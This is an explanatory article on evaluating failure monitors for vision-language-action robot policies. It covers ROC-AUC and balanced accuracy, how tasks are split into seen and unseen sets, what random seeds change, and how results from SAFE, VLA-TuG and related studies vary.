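# Task splits, random seeds and the reported reliability of robot policy monitors

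## What a robot policy monitor is and how it is tested

A robot policy monitor, also called a failure detector, is a program that watches a learned robot controller as it runs and raises an alarm when it predicts that the task will fail. The controller, or policy, is usually a neural network that turns camera images and the robot's state into movements. It learns mainly from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through tasks such as folding clothes or making coffee. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that also takes a written instruction, so one network can attempt many tasks.

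VLAs still fail often, and in ways that are hard to foresee. Agia (2026) notes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that a change in an object's shape or position, in the lighting or in the wording of the instruction can be enough to cause a failure. Earlier evaluations cited in *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) found success rates as high as 80 to 90% on tasks from the policy's own training, and 30 to 60% on new ones. Gu and colleagues want an alarm that comes early enough for the robot to stop, backtrack or ask for help. Engineers can prove before release that some conventional software meets its specification, but deep neural networks are hard to verify this way, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. Much of the checking therefore has to happen while the policy runs.

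### From camera image to alarm

A rollout is one recorded attempt by the policy at one task. At regular intervals, the policy receives new images, the instruction and the robot's current state, and outputs a short chunk of upcoming actions. The robot carries out the first few, and then the policy plans again. After the attempt, a person or the simulator labels the whole rollout a success or a failure.

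*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by whether they read the camera images going into the policy, the activations inside it, or the actions coming out. Some monitors pass the images to a separate vision-language model and ask it how the task is going. Every monitor outputs a failure score at each step, and a higher score means that failure looks more likely. The first time the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot aborts the task or a person takes control.

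SAFE, the monitor that Gu and colleagues built, reads activations. While a VLA works out its next actions, its layers produce long lists of numbers, known as features. SAFE takes the features of the last layer, just before the VLA converts them into actions, and condenses them into a single vector $\mathbf{e}_t$ for step $t$. In the version called SAFE-MLP, a network $g$ with only two layers maps this vector to one number, and a squashing function $\sigma$ brings that number between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total:

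$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(\mathbf{e}_\tau)).$$

As an invented example, suppose the network's outputs over five steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. These add up to scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.1. If the thresholds for those steps are 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7, the alarm goes off only at the fifth step, when 2.1 exceeds 1.7. SAFE's threshold can also change over time, and Gu and colleagues set it from successful rollouts on tasks the monitor was trained on. Another version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network that carries a memory from step to step, and its score stays between 0 and 1.

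To train either version, Gu and colleagues need both successful and failed rollouts, but only one label for each rollout, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed rollout and down at every step of a successful one. It therefore penalizes a low score even in the opening seconds of a failed rollout, when the robot may still be doing everything right. This rewards the network for detecting early signs of trouble, but also for detecting anything else that correlates with failure in the training tasks.

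### How researchers score a monitor

Once a threshold is set, the monitor gives one verdict per rollout. Agia counts a failed rollout as caught if the monitor raises an alarm at any step, and a successful rollout as correctly passed only if the monitor never raises one. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm. Because one step over the threshold is enough to raise an alarm, a long successful rollout has many chances to trigger a false one.

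Plain accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. If a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 rollouts, a monitor that never raises an alarm is useless but still 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged. This monitor scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

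Both of these measures depend on the threshold, unlike ROC-AUC, the measure in most headline results. ROC-AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots failures caught against false alarms as the threshold moves from high to low. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, a paper about radiology, Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed that this area equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a monitor, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen successful one.

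ROC-AUC can be computed by pairing every failed rollout with every successful one. The rule in Hanley and McNeil gives a pair 1 point if the failure has the higher score, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise, and the ROC-AUC is the average over all pairs. For example, three failures with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three successes with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 make nine pairs. The failures at 0.9 and 0.7 each score higher than all three successes, for 6 points. The failure at 0.4 scores higher than two of them, for 2 more. The ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 89%. A monitor that guesses would average 50%.

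ROC-AUC does not reflect the choice of threshold, as the same six scores show. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches two of the three failures and raises a false alarm on one of the three successes, for a balanced accuracy of 67%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm and lifts balanced accuracy to 83%, while ROC-AUC stays at 89%. Multiplying every score by ten would not change ROC-AUC either, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A good ROC-AUC means that a useful threshold may exist, but whoever uses the monitor still has to find it.

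ROC-AUC also doesn't measure how early a warning came, which matters to anyone who needs time to step in. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their own SAFE-MLP baseline on six simulated tasks and got a ROC-AUC of 93% using the highest score in each rollout. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it had caught 8% of the failures by the halfway point and 77% by the end.

The length of a rollout can also reveal its outcome. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, the simulator stops as soon as the robot succeeds and otherwise runs to a time limit, so failed rollouts are always the longest. Elapsed time alone would then separate failures from successes perfectly. SAFE-MLP is more exposed to this problem than most monitors because its running total can only grow. To avoid it, Gu and colleagues cut every LIBERO rollout in their main comparison to the length of the shortest one for the same task and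 compared scores at that point.

The effect is large when a test does not guard against it. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied the same calibration and alarm rules to a simple step counter and to FIPER, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. On one task, PushT, the counter reached a balanced accuracy of 97.1% and FIPER 71.2%. They then recorded 816 new rollouts of another policy, GR00T, and found that changing only the stopping rule raised the counter's balanced accuracy from 50.0% to 96.5%. Cutting all rollouts to the length of the shortest is a sensible remedy, but on four of the FIPER tasks the shortest rollout covers only 16 to 24% of the available time, and a rollout that will fail may not have begun to go wrong by then. Li and colleagues also distinguish whether a score predicts failure from whether acting on the alarm helps, which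 requires a separate experiment that also measures the downsides and delays of acting.

Training and testing a monitor again with different random choices gives a somewhat different ROC-AUC, so researchers do it several times, and nearly every results table reports the mean with a standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how far single values lie from their mean. In *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, Habibzadeh (2025) gives the example of blood sugar in 36 people, with a mean of 106 and a standard deviation of 30. If the values follow a bell curve, about 95% of them, or 34 people, should fall within two standard deviations of the mean, between 46 and 166.

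Suppose three runs of a monitor score 70, 78 and 86. The mean is 78, and the scores differ from it by 8, 0 and 8. Squaring these differences, adding them up, dividing by one less than the number of runs and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 8. The calculation works as well for three values as for 36, but three values are too few to show whether they follow a bell curve.

### The SAFE experiment

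Researchers mostly trained and tested each earlier monitor on a single task. This suits a robot with one job, but a VLA may receive an instruction nobody has tried before, and collecting failures for every new instruction is impractical. Gu and colleagues therefore train one monitor on rollouts from several tasks (the seen tasks) and test it on tasks held out entirely from training (the unseen tasks).

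An "unseen" task here is one that was not used to fit the monitor, although the policy may have been trained on it. *SentryVLA* (2026), which borrows this style of test, explicitly defines the split this way. In the SAFE experiment, the policies that ran on LIBERO had already been fine-tuned on that benchmark.

The experiment has two simulated parts and one on a real robot. LIBERO-10 consists of ten long simulated tasks with varied objects and layouts. SimplerEnv simulates real set-ups for two types of robot. Gu and colleagues train a separate monitor for each type because the policies that control them have different internal features. The real robot is a Franka arm on a table, with tasks such as closing a drawer, putting a marker in a cup and unfolding a cloth.

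| | LIBERO-10 | SimplerEnv | Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST | a reproduction of π0 | π0-FAST |
| Tasks | 10 | 4 per robot type | 13 |
| Unseen tasks in each run | 3 | 1 per robot type | 3 |
| Rollouts per task | 50 | 100 | 30 successes, 30 failures |
| Runs | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Each LIBERO run uses a new random seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices, and a new draw of three tasks to hold out. The seven remaining tasks supply 350 rollouts. The monitor trains on 60% of them (210), and the other 140 are used to test it on familiar tasks and to choose settings such as the learning rate. All 150 rollouts of the three unseen tasks are used only for the final test. Because the task split changes between runs, the monitor's training data and test data both change too.

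The mix of successes and failures differs across the experiments. Gu and colleagues collected equal numbers of successes and failures for each task on the Franka arm, but in simulation they used whatever mix the policies produced. On LIBERO-10, OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of its rollouts and π0 in 85.2%, so π0 provided far fewer failures to learn from. On SimplerEnv, they dropped the task of picking up a Coke can because the policy succeeded 98% of the time, leaving almost no failures to detect.

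On unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP averages a ROC-AUC of 78.0 in simulation and 64.2 on a real Franka arm. The simulation figure is calculated by averaging three runs for each of four pairings of policy and benchmark, then averaging the four results. Given one failed and one successful rollout, the monitor scores the failed one higher about 78 times in 100 in simulation and about 64 times in 100 on the real arm, compared with 50 by chance. Gu and colleagues also report standard deviations, which they interpret as a sign of stable performance.

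Suppose an engineer with the same Franka arm and policy wants to add a fourteenth task. The 64.2 figure comes from five draws of three tasks out of thirteen, with 60 rollouts per task. How much can she infer from it about the new task, or even about the result the same laboratory would get from five more draws?

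## How tasks are divided into seen and unseen

A fourteenth task would be new to the monitor, so the engineer needs the score on unseen tasks. *SAFE* reports a much lower score on unseen tasks for the Franka arm, where SAFE-MLP averages a ROC-AUC of 86.8 on new rollouts of its training tasks and 64.2 on unseen tasks. In simulation the gap is only about 3 points (81.4 and 78.0). With OpenVLA as the policy, SAFE-MLP does slightly better on unseen tasks (73.5 versus 72.7). This may be because the seen and unseen rollouts in any one run come from different tasks, and some tasks are harder to monitor than others.

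### From a list of tasks to a test score

SAFE's LIBERO runs follow a common procedure. Researchers hold out $k$ of $N$ tasks, usually at random, split the rollouts of the other tasks into training and validation sets, choose the settings on the validation rollouts, and test on the unseen tasks last. Each rollout must go entirely into one set, because neighboring moments of one attempt look almost the same, and a monitor trained on one moment could easily judge the next. In SimplerEnv, the three seen tasks for each robot type supply 300 rollouts, about two thirds for training and one third for validation.

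Gu and colleagues also set the alarm threshold on the validation rollouts, which they use to choose the settings and compute the seen-task score. The seen-task score is therefore slightly inflated, because the chosen settings are the ones that did best on those rollouts. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use separate rollouts for each purpose. For their monitor, VLA-TuG, they use 65% of the seen-task rollouts for training, 15% for validation, 10% for setting the threshold and 10% for testing on seen tasks.

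Choosing settings on the unseen tasks would do more damage. For SAFE-MLP with OpenVLA, Gu and colleagues searched over 36 combinations of three ways of condensing the features, three learning rates and four strengths of a penalty on large network weights. As an invented example, suppose all 36 would average 75 on new tasks, but chance moved each measured score with a standard deviation of 3. If the scores moved independently, the best of the 36 would come out at about 81. A team that picked it on the unseen tasks would report 81 but should expect only 75 on the next new task. Real settings tend to do well or badly together, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

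Both Gu and colleagues and Podolinsky and colleagues choose settings using only seen tasks, but a small leak can remain because a task that is unseen in one run is often seen in another. In their real-robot test, Podolinsky and colleagues hold out each of eight tasks in turn, but choose one setting per baseline monitor using the validation scores from all runs combined. Each task therefore influences the settings used when the monitor is tested on that task as "unseen". Gu and colleagues likewise list one chosen setting per policy and benchmark, although their split changes with every run. The effect is probably slight, since the rollouts only help to pick one option from a short list. Choosing the settings separately within each run would remove the leak.

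### New to the monitor or new to the policy

"Unseen" tasks are those the monitor was not trained on. The policy may or may not have been trained on them, and the two halves of the SAFE experiment differ in this respect.

The LIBERO-10 test holds out tasks that the policies were fine-tuned on but the monitor was not trained on. This matches the situation of a company that has trained a robot for ten jobs, collected labelled failures for seven of them, and wants to know whether the monitor will also work on the other three.

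For the Franka arm, Gu and colleagues used a version of π0-FAST fine-tuned on DROID, a large and varied collection of robot demonstrations, and recorded no demonstrations of their own. The policy attempted all thirteen tasks without specific practice, whether or not the monitor had seen them, although DROID may contain similar tasks. This is much closer to the engineer's situation, provided that she gives the policy a new instruction without retraining it. If she first fine-tunes it on the fourteenth task, she also changes the features that the monitor takes as input, and neither half of the experiment covers that case.

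How much the policy has practiced the tasks could matter a good deal to a monitor that works from its internal features. When π0-FAST fails on LIBERO, its features gather in one region whatever the task. Gu and colleagues found no such clear region on the Franka arm, and they suspect that the more diverse tasks there led to more diverse failures. A lack of practice and the move from a simulator to a real robot might also contribute. All of these differ between the two tests, so the fall from 78.0 to 64.2 can't be attributed to any one of them.

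A manufacturer might train a monitor on tasks that the policy has practiced and then let customers type instructions that are new to both. Neither test covers this mixed case, because the policy has practiced every task in the LIBERO test and none in the Franka test. To study it, researchers would have to hold back the same tasks from the policy and the monitor. They would then have to fine-tune the policy again for every split, which takes far more compute than retraining a small monitor.

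Later real-robot tests mostly resemble the LIBERO case. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, fine-tuned their policy on 25 demonstrations of each of eight tasks before holding out any tasks from the monitor. Podolinsky and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on 510 demonstrations covering all eight of their tasks. A higher score on unseen tasks in either experiment would not show that the monitor had improved on SAFE's 64.2, because the policy had already been trained on those tasks.

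*SAFECAST* (2026) concerns another kind of novelty, in which the researchers alter the images or the instruction in a controlled way and rerun the same policy. A monitor could work well on a new task in good light but fail on a familiar one when the images change, or the reverse.

### How many splits there are

The number of ways to keep back $k$ of $N$ tasks is

$$\binom{N}{k} = \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}.$$

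There are $(10 \times 9 \times 8)/(3 \times 2 \times 1) = 120$ ways to choose 3 tasks from 10. A published average over three runs uses three of these 120 splits.

It is also useful to know how many tasks ever get their turn as unseen. A given task escapes one random draw with probability $1-k/N$, and it escapes $R$ independent draws with probability $(1-k/N)^R$. The expected number of tasks that serve as unseen at least once is therefore

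$$N\left[1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^{R}\right].$$

If three of ten tasks are drawn at random as unseen, and the draw is repeated independently three times, an average of $10 \times (1-0.7^3)$, or about 6.6, tasks are unseen at least once. On average, more than three tasks never contribute to the unseen score.

| Test | Kept back | Possible splits | Runs | Tasks tested as unseen, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
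| SAFE, LIBERO-10 | 3 of 10 | 120 | 3 | 6.6 of 10 |
| SAFE, SimplerEnv (each robot type) | 1 of 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.3 of 4 |
| SAFE, Franka arm | 3 of 13 | 286 | 5 | 9.5 of 13 |
| Park and colleagues, LIBERO-10 | 3 of 10 | 120 | 3 | 6.6 of 10 |
| Park and colleagues, each real-robot set | 1 of 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.3 of 4 |

The last column assumes that the splits are drawn independently. If the researchers prevent repeated splits, three runs that each hold out one of four tasks will test exactly three different tasks. The other rows would hardly change.

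Missing a task matters most when that task is unusual. For example, a monitor might have a ROC-AUC of 80 on nine of ten tasks and 50 on the tenth, regardless of which other tasks it trained on. If a run's score is the plain average over its three unseen tasks, a run scores 70 when the hard task is unseen and 80 otherwise. The hard task is unseen in 36 of the 120 possible splits, so the average over all splits is 77.

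Three random draws all miss the hard task 34% of the time, and the researchers would then report a mean of 80 with no spread. If one draw includes the task, which happens 44% of the time, the mean is 76.7, and if two do, it is 73.3. The monitor is equally good in all of these cases. With only one task kept back, the results vary even more, because each run scores either 80 or 50.

One of SAFE's baselines on SimplerEnv shows how much a score from one task can vary. It compares the policy's current features with those of earlier successes and earlier failures, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the data. The baseline has no network to train, so its runs differ only in how the tasks and rollouts were divided. Its ROC-AUC has a standard deviation of 2.8 points on seen tasks and 32.0 on unseen ones.

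The draw of unseen tasks also determines how many failures there are to detect. One of the SimplerEnv robots succeeds in 88% of its attempts to put an eggplant in a basket and in 43% of its attempts to stack cubes. The test of that robot's monitor therefore includes 12 failures if the eggplant task is held out and 57 if the cube task is held out.

### Giving every task a turn

An alternative to random draws is leave-one-task-out testing, where each task is the unseen one in turn. Podolinsky and colleagues do this on their real robot, with five seeds for each of the eight tasks, or 40 runs. The monitor trains on all the tasks but one, which suits someone who wants to add a single task to a working system. This is also a slightly easier test than holding out three tasks, since the monitor has more tasks to learn from. Each run's score still depends entirely on one task, so individual scores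 will vary a lot even when the overall average is reliable.

With disjoint folds, researchers divide the tasks into groups and hold out one group at a time, which takes fewer runs. LIBERO-10 divides into groups of three, three and four, so three runs test all ten tasks once, with the same amount of computation as three random draws. The thirteen Franka tasks need four runs. Gu and colleagues made five random draws, which would on average leave three or four tasks untested. In the invented example, the folds test the hard task exactly once, so the average weighted by the number of tasks in each fold is 77 every time.

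A set of folds is only one way of grouping the tasks, and another grouping would train the monitor on different mixtures of tasks. When training is fast enough, researchers can repeat the whole procedure with new groups or run every split. Gu and colleagues report that a SAFE monitor usually trains in less than a minute on one graphics processor. At that rate, with one fixed choice of settings, all 120 LIBERO splits would take under two hours and all 286 Franka splits under five. Every split uses the same rollouts, so nobody would have to record new ones. Searching all 36 combinations of settings again for each LIBERO split would take up to three days, a substantial amount of computing but much less work than collecting 780 labelled rollouts on a robot arm.

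### How different the unseen tasks are

Neither random draws nor folds control how much an unseen task differs from the seen ones. One set of tasks in Park and colleagues includes placing a yellow cube into a container, doing the same with a green cube, and stacking a red cube on a blue one. If the green cube task is unseen, the seen tasks already include nearly the same movement with the yellow cube. Stacking is a harder test, but either counts as one unseen task out of four. The Franka list also has closely related tasks, such as putting a lid on a pot and taking it off.

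Researchers can instead choose unseen tasks by how much they differ from the training tasks. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) did this in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, which tests programs that judge from video whether an agent has completed its task. In a simulated household, a purpose-built detector had a balanced accuracy of 80.6% on new episodes like those in its training data, 85.4% on new agents doing known tasks, and 49.9% on new agents doing new tasks. The last figure is no better than guessing, and the high accuracy with new agents on known tasks suggests that the new tasks, rather than the new agents, caused the drop. A fine-tuned version of Flamingo, a large vision-language model, reached 59.3% on the new tasks.

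Testing on unseen tasks requires deciding what makes two tasks different. Du and colleagues treat a rephrased instruction as the same task, but they count arranging objects in a square as new if the training tasks mention only arcs and triangles. Counting every new wording as a new task would have mixed easy cases into the hardest test and probably raised the score.

Podolinsky and colleagues apply a finer version of the idea to failure monitors, using 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, an extended benchmark in the LIBERO family. Each task has a skill, such as pushing a button or stacking objects. It also has a signature, which combines the skill with the type of target object, the spatial relation, the landmark and the length of the task. They define three splits:

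- **New task** keeps back individual tasks, while others with the same skill and signature can remain in training.
- **New signature** keeps back every task with certain signatures, so the parts are familiar but the combination is new.
- **New skill** keeps back all the tasks that use one skill. There are eight skills and so eight folds, and each task is unseen in exactly one of them.

They report an early-detection area. A failure counts as caught only if the alarm comes at or before the point where the attempt visibly goes wrong or a person would step in. They plot the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate, take the area up to a false-alarm rate of 40%, and rescale it so that a perfect monitor scores 100. A monitor that flagged rollouts at random in their first moment would score 20, so these scores look much lower than ordinary ROC-AUCs.

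| Split | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | SAFE-LSTM, seen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen | SAFE-MLP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task | 175 | 43 | 64.6 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| New signature | 162 | 56 | 64.7 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| New skill | 159–209 | 9–59 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 23.5 |

Most of SAFE-LSTM's loss comes with the mildest change, new individual tasks, which lowers its area by 24 points. New combinations of familiar parts lower it no further. A new skill lowers it by roughly another 10 points, to about halfway between the new-task result and random flagging.

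The difference between 40.4 and 41.2 is too small to interpret, especially as each figure comes from a single set of unseen tasks. The signature may describe tasks by features that people recognise but the monitor doesn't use, or the 56 tasks kept back may happen to be easier than the 43. The result for new skills depends less on any one set because it averages eight, although these range from 9 to 59 tasks.

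The kind of split can reverse a ranking. SAFE-MLP scores higher than SAFE-LSTM on new tasks and new signatures, but lower on new skills, where it is close to random flagging. Someone who adds variations of existing jobs might therefore choose SAFE-MLP, while someone who expects a robot to learn new movements might choose SAFE-LSTM. An average over randomly chosen tasks would not have revealed this reversal, because a random draw from a large benchmark rarely leaves a whole skill unseen.

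### Fixed or redrawn splits

The new-task and new-signature splits stay the same for every seed, and Podolinsky and colleagues have released the splits of their simulated datasets. Another team can therefore test its monitor on the same 43 or 56 tasks, so neither monitor gets easier tasks. Results are harder to compare when each paper draws its own splits. Gu and colleagues and Park and colleagues both hold out three random tasks from LIBERO-10, but two independent draws have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching, so part of any difference between their results may come from the tasks.

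With a fixed split, nobody can tell how the result would change with other tasks. The three runs on the new-task split vary the training rollouts and the monitor's starting values but never the 43 tasks, so the standard deviation across them does not measure this. Podolinsky and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that they cannot redraw the tasks because the tasks define the change that the split is meant to test. This is convincing when the split holds out a whole skill, but less so for the new-task split, where a different 43 tasks with familiar skills and signatures would seem to test the same thing.

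Fixed splits also become less useful as they are reused. If many teams try many ideas and publish those that score well on the same 43 tasks, the field is choosing its settings on the unseen tasks. This is the same problem as in the example of the 36 combinations, but it happens over several years and without anyone doing anything improper.

A published list of several splits would avoid most of this conflict. Every team could run the same splits, which would keep papers comparable, and the variation between splits would show how much the results depend on which tasks are unseen. The list would still cover only the tasks in the benchmark. Gu and colleagues designed the thirteen Franka tasks themselves, and running all 286 splits would give a precise average for those thirteen only. The engineer would still have to judge whether her own task resembles them and whether it requires a movement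 that none of them contains.

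## What a random seed changes and what it leaves fixed

SAFE-MLP averages 64.2 on unseen Franka tasks, with a standard deviation of 5.9 over five runs. The runs in *SAFE* differ in both random seed and task split, so the 5.9 combines the effects of both. To interpret it, the engineer needs to know what a new seed changes and what stays the same in all five runs.

A computer produces "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting number, the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, so a program that takes its random choices from that sequence will make the same choices again. "Three seeds" can mean quite different things in two papers, because one program may use the sequence to pick the unseen tasks while another uses it only to set up a network.

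### The choices behind one run

The network's initial weights are the most familiar of these choices. Training starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps, so two runs on identical data usually produce different networks. Both may fit the seen tasks equally well but rank the rollouts of an unseen task differently, because the training data do not determine that ranking.

A seed can also set the order in which the network processes the training rollouts. The order matters when each batch holds only some of the rollouts, because each batch changes the weights before the next is processed. Podolinsky and colleagues train VLA-TuG on 32 rollouts at a time. SAFE's batches hold up to 512 rollouts, more than the 210 used for training in a LIBERO run or the roughly 200 for each SimplerEnv robot. Each of SAFE's training steps in simulation therefore uses all the rollouts, so their order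 should make no difference.

The shuffle of rollouts from seen tasks determines which ones train the monitor, which set its threshold and which test it. In a LIBERO run, about 30 of the 50 rollouts of each seen task go into training. If a task has only one or two failures of a rare kind, the shuffle may leave them all out of training.

A new choice of unseen tasks has the widest effect, since it replaces some of the training tasks as well as the test tasks.

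Monitors that depend on only a few of these choices are useful for comparison. One baseline in *SAFE* takes the highest uncertainty, or entropy, among the tokens that π0-FAST produces before converting them into actions. It has no weights to train, so a given stored rollout gets the same score in every run. On LIBERO, its ROC-AUC still has a standard deviation of 13.3 on seen tasks and 19.6 on unseen ones, compared with 2.8 and 5.7 for SAFE-MLP. Changing the test tasks and rollouts can therefore produce a large spread without any randomness in training. SAFE-MLP's 5.7 may not arise in the same way, because a weak score may depend more on the task than a good one does.

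### What stays the same in every run

The published code for *SAFE* has two stages. The first runs the policy and saves its rollouts, and the second trains and tests SAFE and the baselines on them. Anyone can download the Franka rollouts and repeat the second stage without a robot. A new seed in that stage changes how the program uses the rollouts, but not the rollouts themselves. Podolinsky and colleagues also reuse recorded attempts, 3,180 in simulation and 399 on a real robot.

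The policy has its own randomness. π0, for example, turns random noise into a chunk of actions, so it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from the same starting position. With stored rollouts, this sampling happens only once. The LIBERO attempts in SAFE also begin from a list of starting positions that comes with the benchmark. On a real robot, new attempts would differ slightly in lighting and in where a person places the objects, and the standard deviation across monitor seeds doesn't include those differences.

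Suppose the policy fails 12 of its 50 recorded attempts at one task, and by luck all 12 failures are unusually obvious. Every run that holds out this task will use the same 12 failures, so the task will look easy to monitor. Only new attempts could show that the sample was lucky. Even an average over all 120 LIBERO splits would depend on the luck of the same 500 rollouts.

The policy's weights stay fixed too. If someone fine-tuned the same policy again with a different seed, its internal features would change, and a monitor that uses those features might do better or worse. This matters little to the engineer, who has the same policy as the laboratory, but more to a company that fine-tunes its own. SAFE's settings also stay fixed from run to run, so the spread in results doesn't reflect the different settings another search might have chosen.

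Changing the seed also leaves labeling errors in place. The early-detection area that Podolinsky and colleagues report depends on when each failed attempt goes wrong, which they had Gemini, Google's multimodal model, mark from video. To test the effect of these labels, they moved every failure time two seconds later without retraining. VLA-TuG's area on unseen tasks rose from 40.2 to 42.3 on the new-task split and from 47.0 to 49.1 on the new-signature split. Both increases are larger than the standard deviations across seeds, which are 1.2 and 0.6 respectively. On the real robot, VLA-TuG leads SAFE-LSTM by 25.8 to 25.1, but shifting the failure times by one second puts SAFE-LSTM ahead.

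### Splitting up the variance

The sources of variation are easier to keep apart in a formula. Write $y_{ij}$ for the score of a monitor on task split $i$ with seed $j$, where the seed now stands for every random choice in training except the split:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

The first term, $\mu$, is the average over all splits and seeds. The split effect $a_i$ is positive for an easy split and negative for a hard one, and the seed effect $b_j$ does the same for lucky and unlucky seeds. The interaction $c_{ij}$ allows a seed to work well on one split and badly on another. Rollout noise, $e_{ij}$, is the luck of the particular attempts in the test. If these parts vary independently, their variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations, add up:

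$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sigma^2_{\text{split}} + \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}.$$

Because the squares of the standard deviations add, the largest source of variation has the most effect on the total. If splits alone gave a standard deviation of 8 points and seeds alone gave 3, the two together would give $\sqrt{64+9}$, or about 8.5. A team that removed all the randomness from training would lower its reported standard deviation by only about half a point.

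When every run uses both a new split and a new seed, the researchers observe only the combined effect of the two on the scores. The invented scores below show how much this can hide.

| | Monitor A, seed 1 | Monitor A, seed 2 | Monitor A, seed 3 | Monitor B, seed 1 | Monitor B, seed 2 | Monitor B, seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | 68 | 69 | 67 | 68 | 76 | 86 |
| Split 2 | 76 | 77 | 78 | 69 | 77 | 84 |
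| Split 3 | 86 | 84 | 85 | 67 | 78 | 85 |

Suppose a team tests split 1 with seed 1, split 2 with seed 2 and split 3 with seed 3. Both monitors score 68, 77 and 85, with a mean of 76.7 and a standard deviation of 8.5, but their scores vary for different reasons. Changing the seed moves monitor A's score on any one split by at most 2 points, so retraining it would achieve little, and it would be more useful to find out why the tasks in split 1 are hard. Monitor B averages 76.7 on every split, but changing the seed can move its score by 15 points or more. Training several copies of monitor B and averaging their failure scores might remove much of this variation.

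The table also shows a small interaction between seed and split. For monitor A, seed 3 gives the lowest score on split 1 and the highest on split 2, so no seed is best on both.

Filling in the whole grid takes nine training runs instead of three. A SAFE monitor trains in under a minute, so all nine runs take less than ten minutes. The grid separates the effect of the split from the effect of the seed, but it can't distinguish a hard split from unlucky test rollouts, because each task always comes with the same stored rollouts. Telling those two apart requires new rollouts of the same tasks, or an estimate of the rollout noise from the stored ones.

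Varying the seed and the split one at a time takes fewer runs than varying them together. With the split fixed, the variance across seeds includes both the seed effect and the interaction between seed and split. The variance across splits with the seed fixed also includes this interaction, along with rollout noise, so adding the two variances would count the interaction twice.

### Data and initial weights in other fields

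Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured sources of variation one at a time on five problems: image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness in training, they trained a model 200 times, changing only the random values for that source. To vary the data, they drew a new training set at random from the available examples, allowing repeats, and tested on the examples left over.

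New data changed the scores most. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. That effect is still not negligible, since half the variance corresponds to 71% of the standard deviation. Bouthillier and colleagues also warn that these contributions are not independent, so adding them up does not give the total variance.

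They then repeated the search for good settings 20 times with each of three search methods. On average, repeating the search produced as much variance as changing the initial weights. A results table whose runs all use the same settings therefore leaves out a source of variance about as large as the initial weights, which people usually associate with seeds.

In these experiments, "data" means a new sample of the same kind of examples, which is closer to the shuffle of seen rollouts than to a new set of unseen tasks. A new task can involve objects and movements absent from the training data, so the choice of tasks may well matter more than the shuffle, but these experiments do not test this.

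Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomizing as many sources of variation as possible, because the average then depends less on any one arbitrary choice. Ideally, researchers would repeat the search for settings in every run, but that takes a lot of computing. Searching once and randomizing many other choices came closer to that ideal than randomizing only a few, and took 51 times less computing than repeating the search.

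This advice supports changing the split and the seed together, as Gu and colleagues do. Three runs on three splits tell a reader more about how a monitor performs on new tasks than three runs on one split. However, nobody can tell afterwards whether the split or the seed made the results differ. Keeping the split fixed shows the effect of the seed, but the average then depends on one set of unseen tasks.

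### Fixed and redrawn tasks in one paper

Podolinsky and colleagues use both designs, so their standard deviations are unusually informative. On the new-task and new-signature splits, all three seeds use the same unseen test rollouts. On LIBERO-10, each seed holds out a different set of three tasks. The eight new-skill folds also hold out different tasks, but they use the same benchmark and policy as the two fixed splits.

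The table gives the early-detection area on unseen tasks, where random flagging scores 20, with its standard deviation.

| | New task, 43 fixed tasks | New signature, 56 fixed tasks | New skill, 9–59 tasks per fold | LIBERO-10 with GR00T, 3 redrawn tasks | LIBERO-10 with π0.5, 3 redrawn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 40.2 ± 1.2 | 47.0 ± 0.6 | 39.0 ± 7.0 | 47.4 ± 13.5 | 47.9 ± 20.9 |
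| SAFE-LSTM | 40.4 ± 2.3 | 41.2 ± 7.1 | 30.1 ± 8.5 | 51.2 ± 8.4 | 34.9 ± 3.5 |
| SAFE-MLP | 42.3 ± 2.9 | 46.2 ± 2.3 | 23.5 ± 12.4 | 39.2 ± 9.4 | 39.9 ± 15.1 |
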